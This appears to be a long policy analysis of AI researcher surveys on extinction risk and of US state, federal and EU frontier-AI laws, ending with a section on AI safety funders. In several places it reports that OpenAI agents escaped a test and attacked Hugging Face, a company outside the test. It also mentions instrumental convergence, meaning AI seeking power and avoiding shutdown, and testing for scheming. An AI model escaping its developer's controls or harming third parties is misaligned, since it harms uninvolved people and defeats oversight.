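Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five major AI conferences or in a leading journal. AI Impacts received 2,052 replies (about 10%) and had 1,580 respondents left after removing people it had invited by mistake. Staff of the frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at these venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*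 calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. That can't be right, because the project's own October 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

### Afraid of extinction, divided over speed

AI Impacts asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. The mean estimate was about 18%. These are guesses about something that has never happened, but they show that many researchers share the fear of campaigners and people who resign from AI labs.

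The project also asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers from October 2023, and Portfolio reports the later ones.

| Preferred speed | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | 38% | 34% |
| Current speed | 27% | 29% |
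| Slower | 35% | 34% |
| of which "much slower" | 5% | 9% |

The share who wanted AI to slow down hardly changed in 14 months, but the share who wanted it much slower nearly doubled. Even so, almost two-thirds of respondents in the later survey preferred the current speed or a faster one.

This question is a poor measure of support for a pause. AI Impacts told respondents to assume any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they didn't have to worry about China or a rival company overtaking a developer that slowed down. Someone could answer "slower" and still oppose an American pause. AI Impacts also didn't offer an option to stop. People who want an indefinite halt would presumably have chosen "much slower", which suggests they were a small minority in December 2024. But that was long before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and some respondents may have changed their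 minds since.

Researchers agree much more about safety research. In the 2024 survey, 72% wanted society to give it more priority, compared with 70% in 2023. AI Impacts defines safety research broadly, including making models easier to interpret and studying policy, so someone who opposes every new AI law could still want it to have more priority.

### Why fear of extinction doesn't imply a pause

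To decide whether to support a pause, a researcher needs to know how much it would reduce the risk and what its downsides would be. Suppose one researcher puts the risk of extinction at 20% and thinks a pause would reduce it only to 19%, because developers would carry on with the same methods afterwards. Another puts the risk at 5% and thinks a pause would reduce it to 1%. The second researcher has more reason to want a pause, despite thinking extinction is less likely, because they expect the pause to reduce the risk by four percentage points rather than one.

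Most researchers also expect AI to do a lot of good. In 2023, 68% thought that AI able to outperform people at every task was more likely to have good results than bad ones. Almost half of these optimists still saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad result, such as extinction. They may be willing to take that chance for the benefits, or may hope to reduce it without slowing AI development.

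Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* gives two other reasons why people who fear extinction keep building AI. They think nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, and they expect less responsible rivals to build it first if they stop. In the 2024 survey, respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. A researcher who expects the danger to arrive that late could also reasonably think a pause now would be premature.

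Not everyone accepts the argument about rivals. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Reuters that AI companies could stop on their own, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. He put the chance of human extinction at about 50% in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. Palisade says the people it interviewed aren't representative. It found them through its own contacts, and many had worked on safety.

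### How wording changes the answers

In 2023, AI Impacts asked one group of AI researchers how likely "future AI advances" were to cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, and the mean answer was 16.2%. It asked another group how likely this was to result from humans' inability to control advanced AI, and the mean was 19.4%. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the most likely explanation is that mentioning loss of control made the danger easier to imagine.

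The choice of average also affects how much opinion appears to have shifted. From 2023 to 2024, the median answer to the first question doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share of people answering 10% or more rises from just under half to just over half.

Other changes of wording have had far larger effects. In AI Impacts' 2024 results, researchers' forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over every task by 2042, but every occupation only by 2098. Grace and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI fell by a factor of nearly a million when the question included examples of very unlikely events. AI researchers are probably harder to sway, since they have more practice with numbers and have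 thought more about AI, but their answers are still too sensitive to wording for a policy to depend on whether they say 5% or 10%.

### Who answers, and who counts as an expert?

Nine out of ten people invited to the 2024 survey didn't respond. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results would overstate researchers' concern. AI Impacts acknowledges links to the AI safety community, which gives critics another reason to check the results.

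AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the 2023 survey, which had a 15% response rate and used nearly the same method. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit in annoyance when extinction came up. The best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk estimate of 5%, the same as everyone else's.

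This makes it very unlikely that committed campaigners produced the 2023 result. They probably didn't produce the 2024 one either. In 2023, only 10.3% of respondents said the subject was a particular interest. If the share was the same in 2024, and all of these people put the risk at 10% or more, removing them would lower the 51% only to about 45%. Some sceptics may also have refused to take part because they think such surveys are silly. AI Impacts has heard of a few cases but doesn't know how many.

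Researchers who publish at AI conferences are only one possible group of experts, and other groups give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who chose to attend an event on the subject at Harvard University gave a mean extinction risk of 50.5%, on a question adapted from AI Impacts. Participants in an earlier forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute put the risk this century at about 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

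IDM mainly covers a study in which MIT researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. This sounds much more alarming than AI Impacts' result, but a catastrophe could mean over a million deaths, losses of more than $100bn, or severe damage to democracy or privacy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that nearly all the experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years and only 4% worked at frontier companies. People who choose to study a risk probably take it more seriously than their colleagues do, though they also know more about it.

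Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put it at 60–80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, while a third group said nobody knows enough to make an estimate. An average would leave out this third group, whose view may be the most sensible of the three.

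### Do researchers want regulation?

In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, 56% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The same share worried more that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. So at least some experts must be optimistic about AI and also want more regulation than they expect to get.

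In a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, only 3% of the more than 4,000 respondents named existential risk as their main concern. This is weak grounds for dismissing the campaigners, because a researcher can think AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity and still spend more time worrying about something else. The response rate was also only 4%.

AI Impacts' results also suggest that researchers are more concerned about other dangers. In the 2024 survey, 83% of respondents thought AI's ability to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and about 70% said the same of authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations. Only 46% said so of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

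The most recent survey, by the technology news site Cybernews, questioned only 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Almost 40% wanted frontier development to slow down. Sandle (2026), apparently describing the same survey in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. If it is the same survey, over 10% wanted development to stop.

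About 64% of the Cybernews respondents found it very or somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Many of them therefore saw that risk as plausible without wanting development to slow or stop. With only 103 respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points, and this sample probably wasn't random. The survey also followed a month of dramatic news about AI. For these reasons, comparing it with AI Impacts' survey doesn't show that researchers have turned against frontier AI.

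Researchers had been less sure that AI would soon speed up its own development. In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. They put the chance that AI progress would triple in speed by 2029 at 8–20%, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). In the Cybernews survey, 26% thought AI could already improve itself in a repeating loop. The two groups answered different questions, so the results don't prove that opinion has shifted.

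### Why do experts disagree?

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He found two main groups, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent people may not be able to control. Of the experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power and avoid being shut down. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas.

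Field's survey can't show whether reading more would make sceptics worry more, as AI safety advocates might conclude. It may for some, but people who already find an argument convincing are also more likely to learn its vocabulary.

Field also asked when people should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the four possible answers, which ranged from never building it to developing more powerful systems as fast as possible, and included "eventually, but not soon". This is a better question than AI Impacts' question about speed, because respondents could reject the goal altogether.

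More reading and discussion don't seem to be enough to settle disagreements about AI risk. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 11 people who were worried about AI discuss it at length with 11 sceptics. By the end, the worried group still put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20%, and the sceptics at about 0.1%. The two groups agreed about much of what would happen in the next few years. They disagreed mostly about how quickly AI would transform the world after that, and about how much evidence people should need before taking an unprecedented danger seriously. One more incident or test result therefore seems unlikely to settle the argument.

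### Researchers who fit neither camp

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the idea of AI as a coming superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare it to electricity, which took decades to change almost everything. They think that after a capable model is invented, companies still have to build useful products, and people and institutions have to change how they work, which is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

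Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI system can act only through the access people give it, so more intelligence doesn't automatically bring more power. They want developers to audit and monitor these systems and strictly limit their access. They also argue that nobody can make a model safe in isolation, because the same model can help one person write an honest email and another run a scam. They would put many of the defences outside the model, such as in email filters and better computer security.

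They oppose rules that let only a few trusted organisations build powerful AI, because such rules are hard to enforce and concentrate power. They prefer to make society more resilient, and support incident reporting, whistleblower protections and more transparency. So they want some regulation but would reject a treaty like MIRI's.

Both sides of this argument can cite the Hugging Face attack. The agents caused trouble because ordinary security failed, and Narayanan and Kapoor recommend better security. But their case also depends on developers being able to keep capable systems inside the limits they set, which one of the world's leading AI companies had just failed to do.

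Yann LeCun rejects fears of extinction more bluntly. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both warn about losing control of AI. In 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He argues that language models lack the planning ability and understanding of the physical world that human-level intelligence requires. He also thinks that being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate others, so engineers could build smarter machines that stay within limits, much as they gradually learned to build safe jet engines.

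If LeCun is wrong about language models, his case depends on the second argument, the one Hinton and Bengio dispute. Engineers made jet engines safe partly by learning from crashes, and that method doesn't work if the first serious failure is irreversible. LeCun replies that researchers will build up to powerful systems gradually and correct problems along the way. He accepts rules for AI products but told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that regulating research and development was "incredibly counterproductive". He worked for Meta at the time and has since founded his own AI company, so he has a commercial interest in light regulation of research.

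Many AI ethics scholars also dismiss talk of superintelligence, but they want strict rules. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Faulty systems like these can harm people even if superintelligence is far away.

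When FLI published its 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, Gebru and three co-authors of an earlier paper on the dangers of language models criticised it for worrying about imaginary "powerful digital minds". They wanted attention on companies that exploit workers, take data without permission and concentrate power. But they also asked for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their systems produce. Such laws could cost an AI company more than some of the transparency rules that AI safety advocates have supported.

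Struckman and Kupiec's interviews showed that many signatories of the pause letter also worried more about misinformation or lost jobs than about extinction. Support for heavy regulation therefore does not show that someone believes in an AI apocalypse. Gebru, for example, supports such regulation but has spent years arguing that doomers distract people from the harm AI is already doing.

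## Do the proposed laws match what their opponents say of them?

People want strict rules for such different reasons that a bill's text is a better guide to what it would do than its supporters' motives. The most disputed bill so far is California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024. It had passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Its opponents included Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. Critics commonly claimed that it would jail developers, end open models and crush start-ups.

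### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied only to "covered models". A new model counted if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100m. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted if the extra training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10m. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

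Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build an off switch, and publish a safety and security protocol explaining how the company would test for "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500m of damage. It also covered damage on that scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The definition also included "other grave harms" of comparable severity, a vague phrase that would have given courts wide discretion.

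The developer could not have released the model, or used it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. The developer would also have had to report any safety incident to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

The off switch had to be able to stop training and every copy of the model under the developer's control. The developer chose the conditions for using it, and the bill set no date or level of capability at which it had to be used. However, a court could have ordered a company that broke the law to stop.

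The bill changed a lot in the legislature. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analysed the March version, which set up a state body to oversee the development of these models. In the final text, a nine-member board mainly approves regulations that another agency writes. The sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care, a standard that courts already use in negligence cases. The $10m floor for fine-tuning was another late addition.

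### Jail and open models

The final text's enforcement section contains only civil remedies. The Attorney General could have sued a developer whose violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a later violation. For a model trained with $100m of computing power, those limits would have been $10m and $30m. Courts could also have awarded damages, including punitive damages.

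The claim about jail had some basis in earlier versions of the bill, which required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. But perjury requires a person to lie knowingly, so even under those versions an honest developer would not have gone to jail because someone misused their model. Wiener removed the perjury clause in August 2024, and anyone who repeated the claim afterwards was describing an old draft. The Sanders-Casar bill does include prison sentences, so the claim would be accurate for that bill.

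The claim about open models is harder to dismiss, because a developer can't switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded. The final text limits the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls, which addresses some critics' worry that the duty would make open release impossible.

The release rule was a bigger problem. A developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives, including many modified copies, would cause critical harm. It also had to test for what could happen after other people modified the model, which under the bill's definition included removing the safeguards. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can filter requests and ban abusive users, but one that publishes the model can't, so it would have had to ask whether the model was safe enough without its safeguards. The bill could have allowed a closed release of a sufficiently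 capable model and forbidden an open one.

This falls well short of ending open models. Most were far below the bill's thresholds, and the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. But opponents were right that developers of the largest open models couldn't know in advance how much care was enough. The final text lists factors for a court to weigh, such as how a company's protocol compares with its competitors', and describes them as "relevant but not conclusive".

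### A start-up with $1 million

A start-up that spent $1m fine-tuning a larger company's covered model wouldn't have counted as a developer, so it wouldn't have had to write a protocol, hire an auditor, report incidents or build an off switch. Its spending would have been far below the $10m floor. Judging by the ratio of computing power to cost in the bill's thresholds, $1m buys between 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁴ operations, at most a tenth of the computing threshold for fine-tuning.

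The larger company would have remained responsible for the original model, and the bill would have voided any contract terms that shifted its liability to the start-up. The bill is unclear on whether the company would also have been responsible for the start-up's version. The final text counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10m. Read literally, this excludes the start-up's $1m version, unless the start-up combined it with other software.

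This looks like a drafting mistake. It matters most for open models, because people can often remove their safeguards for far less than $10m. A court might still have held the larger company liable for making the harm possible by releasing the original model.

A start-up that spent $11m adapting another company's model, using enough computing power, would have taken on all of SB 1047's duties, as would a young company that spent more than $100m training its own model, even if it had no revenue. The claim that the bill would crush start-ups was therefore wrong about nearly all of them, but a few well-funded ones would have faced the same duties as Google. Others could have suffered indirectly if larger companies had stopped publishing models for them to adapt. In his veto message, Newsom made almost the opposite complaint, that the bill ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

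### What supporters left out

Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. That description understates the bill's effect, because a legal duty would bind companies that could otherwise drop their commitments, as Anthropic later did with its pledge to pause.

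The bill also contained many provisions that a company could reasonably call new. It would have required a senior executive to sign a yearly statement of compliance, and developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It would have let courts look past corporate structures that a company had set up to avoid liability. Operators of very large computing clusters would have had to collect identity and payment details from customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' training.

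Another difficulty was that developers had to write the protocol before training began, when nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do. That may be a fair requirement for a company about to spend $100m on a single model, but it goes beyond writing down what developers already do.

### The state laws that passed

California tried again with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500m. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model. The law also protects whistleblowers. The codified text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people,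 or to more than $1bn in damage.

A company with a weak plan can comply with SB 53 by following that plan. This is the main difference from SB 1047, which would have made the company liable if its precautions weren't good enough.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans, but it gives them 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Fines are up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. Illinois has its own frontier safety law, SB 315, which the office of Representative Lori Trahan groups with California's and New York's.

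Lobbying helped to weaken the California and New York laws. The Hindustan Times reports that both would have had higher penalties and exposed companies to more liability without opposition from groups such as Leading the Future, the super PAC that later campaigned against the RAISE Act's sponsor, Alex Bores. The change is easiest to see in New York, where legislators passed a version in June 2025 with fines of up to $10m and $30m and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version Hochul agreed to has fines a tenth as large and no such ban. In California, it is hard to separate the effect of lobbying from the governor's own views, because the legislators who wrote SB 53 knew that Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill.

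SB 53 didn't apply when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, less than seven months after the law took effect. According to the Hindustan Times, this was because the attack happened in an "evaluation phase" designed to elicit bad behaviour. Under SB 53, a model's deception of its developer is reportable only outside such tests, and a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. Hugging Face was a real company that hadn't agreed to take part in the test.

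SB 1047 might have covered the attack. Its definition of a safety incident included a critical failure of technical controls that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, with no exception for tests. To treat the attack as outside this definition, OpenAI would have had to argue that it did not demonstrably increase that risk.

### Heavier rules in Europe

The European Union's AI Act goes further than any of these state laws. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Developers of smaller general-purpose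 models mostly have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data.

The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15m, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $20bn could face a fine of up to $600m, while the maximum under SB 53 is $1m per violation.

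The Act exempts open models from some of the paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk. The start-up with $1m would probably escape most duties here too, because under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Although the Commission can take a model off the European market, the Act sets no limit on how capable a model may become and gives no explicit power to stop a company from training one.

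### Should federal law override the states?

The United States has no comparable federal law, and much of the argument in Washington has been about whether federal law should override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

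The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor a federal agency can cancel state laws this way. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) shows that pressure may still lead states to change their laws. Colorado faced lawsuits from Musk's xAI and the Justice Department over its 2024 AI Act and replaced the Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled. EPIC says the new version lacks many important safety and testing requirements.

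Supporters of preemption say state laws form an expensive patchwork. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding them would save the federal government about $600bn through 2035. About $561bn of this is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, so the figure is of very little use for judging the cost of complying with any particular law. The CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, but only 131 became law.

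The objection that state laws form a patchwork is stronger than the estimate. Matt Schruers, who runs the CCIA, points to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He also worries that small businesses will withdraw from states where compliance is too hard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A federal law could fix such conflicts without being weak.

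The White House has also opposed quite modest state laws. In February 2026 it told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, and considered the bill "unfixable". According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill would have required developers with at least $500m in revenue to publish a safety plan, publish a child-protection plan for popular chatbots, and report incidents within 15 days. It would also have let whistleblowers sue. Most of this resembles California's SB 53, which the leading AI companies already have to obey. The bill passed a House committee without dissent and died in the Senate.

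### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a graduate degree in AI, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, the same week OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape. The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called it the strongest and most comprehensive set of AI rules yet proposed federally. The act grew out of a 269-page draft that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

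*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses the 10²⁶ threshold and requires a developer to count the computing power it uses to modify an earlier model. Duties rise with the developer's size. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department. Large developers would also need an outside body to certify that they follow their chosen safety framework. For very large developers, a licensed evaluator would judge whether their safety practices were good enough, a requirement much closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53.

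The bill would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on LessWrong, notes that a developer would have to report any loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt. The bill has an exception, much like California's, for deception in tests designed to provoke it, but a developer would still have to report a model that escaped its test, because that would be a loss of control.

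As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those three areas are the core of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, Trahan published an outline that would change this clause to a federal minimum, leaving stricter state laws in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan hadn't released a full text by the end of November.

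A floor would make the law harder to attack as a favor to the industry, but it wouldn't give companies the single set of rules they want. Someone would also have to decide whether a state law that is stricter in one respect and looser in another counts as more protective.

### Who could switch a model off?

The FRONTIER Act's most powerful section would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model in an emergency. According to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), the Secretary would first have to find in writing that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, though a preliminary finding would be enough for a provisional order. Since "imminent" means present or impending, officials wouldn't have to wait for a disaster. A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the Secretary of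 Homeland Security a similar power but wouldn't let officials suspend training.

Anthropic's draft bill sets tighter limits on when the government could suspend a model. Commerce officials would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend it, and no other agency could halt it on its own, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's controls, and the potential harm would have to exceed SB 53's thresholds.

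Anthropic has a reason to want a judge involved, because the administration has attacked it by name and officials can already interrupt access to models in other ways. Anthropic halted access to two of its models from 12 June to 1 July because of US export controls, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* A judge would make it harder for officials to use a safety law to punish a company they dislike. Involving one would also take time, which matters if hundreds of agents are already attacking someone.

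In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have negotiated their own bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, calls the bill the most likely way for Congress to act in 2026, but reports that the negotiators were already arguing about how far it should go.

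Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a version of the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill. That version would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up tests of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The tests would check for dangers including loss of control, weaponisation and "scheming behavior".

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. The Democrats' majorities will be too small to override a veto, so to enact a bill they will need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

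### Which laws would halt development?

The table places the main laws and bills on the six-step scale, from no new rules (1) to a ban (6).

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Step | What officials or courts could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Rejected by the Senate, 2025 | 1 | State regulation |
| SB 53 | In force | 2 | No power to block a model |
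| RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | 2 | No power to block a model |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed, 2024 | 3 | Use or release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk |
| EU AI Act | In force | 3 | Sale of a model in the EU |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending, under revision | 3 | Training, release or use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft | Circulated to lawmakers | 3 | A dangerous model, with a judge's order |
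| Sanders-Casar bill | Proposed | 5 and 6 | All "advanced AI" until rules exist, and superintelligence indefinitely |

Illinois' SB 315 belongs on at least the second step. Of the laws and bills here, only the Sanders-Casar bill would halt development of a whole class of AI systems. The FRONTIER Act comes closest of the rest, because it could stop the training of an unreleased model.

Opponents can still argue that a strict enough safety standard would amount to a ban, because no company could meet it. That would be a serious objection to a law that demanded proof of safety. It is much weaker against SB 1047, which would have required courts to consider how a developer's precautions compared with those of its competitors, because companies could not all have compared badly with one another at once.

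## Do the advocates form a single organised camp?

Most AI bills in the United States wouldn't stop anyone from building AI, but critics can reply that the people promoting them have a larger plan. Many of those people depend on the same few donors, have worked for the same few organisations, and know one another socially.

### Where the money comes from

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest of these donors. It mostly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168m to AI safety in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1bn in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352m, slightly more than in all of 2025. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* records one Coefficient Giving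 grant, recommended in September 2025, of $28.7m over three years for a single research non-profit.

Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Twelve advisers took part in a 2025 round that was expected to distribute $34.92m, according to the fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). Tallinn and the advisers estimate how much good extra money would do at each organisation, and the fund bases its recommended grants on those estimates (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers 89 recommended organisations and puts AI's share at 86%, or about $30m.

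A third funder, Longview Philanthropy, directed over $60m in 2025, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026). Even if all of that went to AI safety, Coefficient Giving would still have supplied about four-fifths of the three funders' combined total of roughly $440m.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is the main exception, because Vitalik Buterin's 2021 donation gave it large funds of its own. But one of the other donors, Tallinn, helped to found it.

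The two best-known donors to AI safety were also early investors in Anthropic, the AI company that talks about safety most. Tallinn led its $124m funding round in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part, according to Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter article that argues that a coordinated network exists. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* also lists Tallinn with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the supporters of a research fund of over $10m.

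A critic can argue that funding makes a field more uniform without showing that any donor gives orders. If one organisation supplies most of a field's money, everyone in the field has a reason not to annoy it. People who disagree with it may struggle to get hired, and after a few years the whole field may be saying the same things without anyone having planned it. This argument is much better than the talk of "psyops", because it doesn't depend on a secret plan and it describes how patronage often works.

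The totals are a poor measure of political spending, though. Coefficient Giving's figures cover technical research, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people). Most of the FAR.AI grant's stated purposes concern research, although it also pays for a governance team. Studying why models deceive their users isn't lobbying, so the expected $1bn isn't a campaign budget. Critics have more reason to worry about fieldbuilding, since some of the people it trains go on to work in government.

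### Fellows, colleagues and spouses

In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places people with technical knowledge in temporary government posts. Critics told *Politico* that the programme drew lawmakers' attention away from the harm AI was already doing and towards far-off catastrophes.

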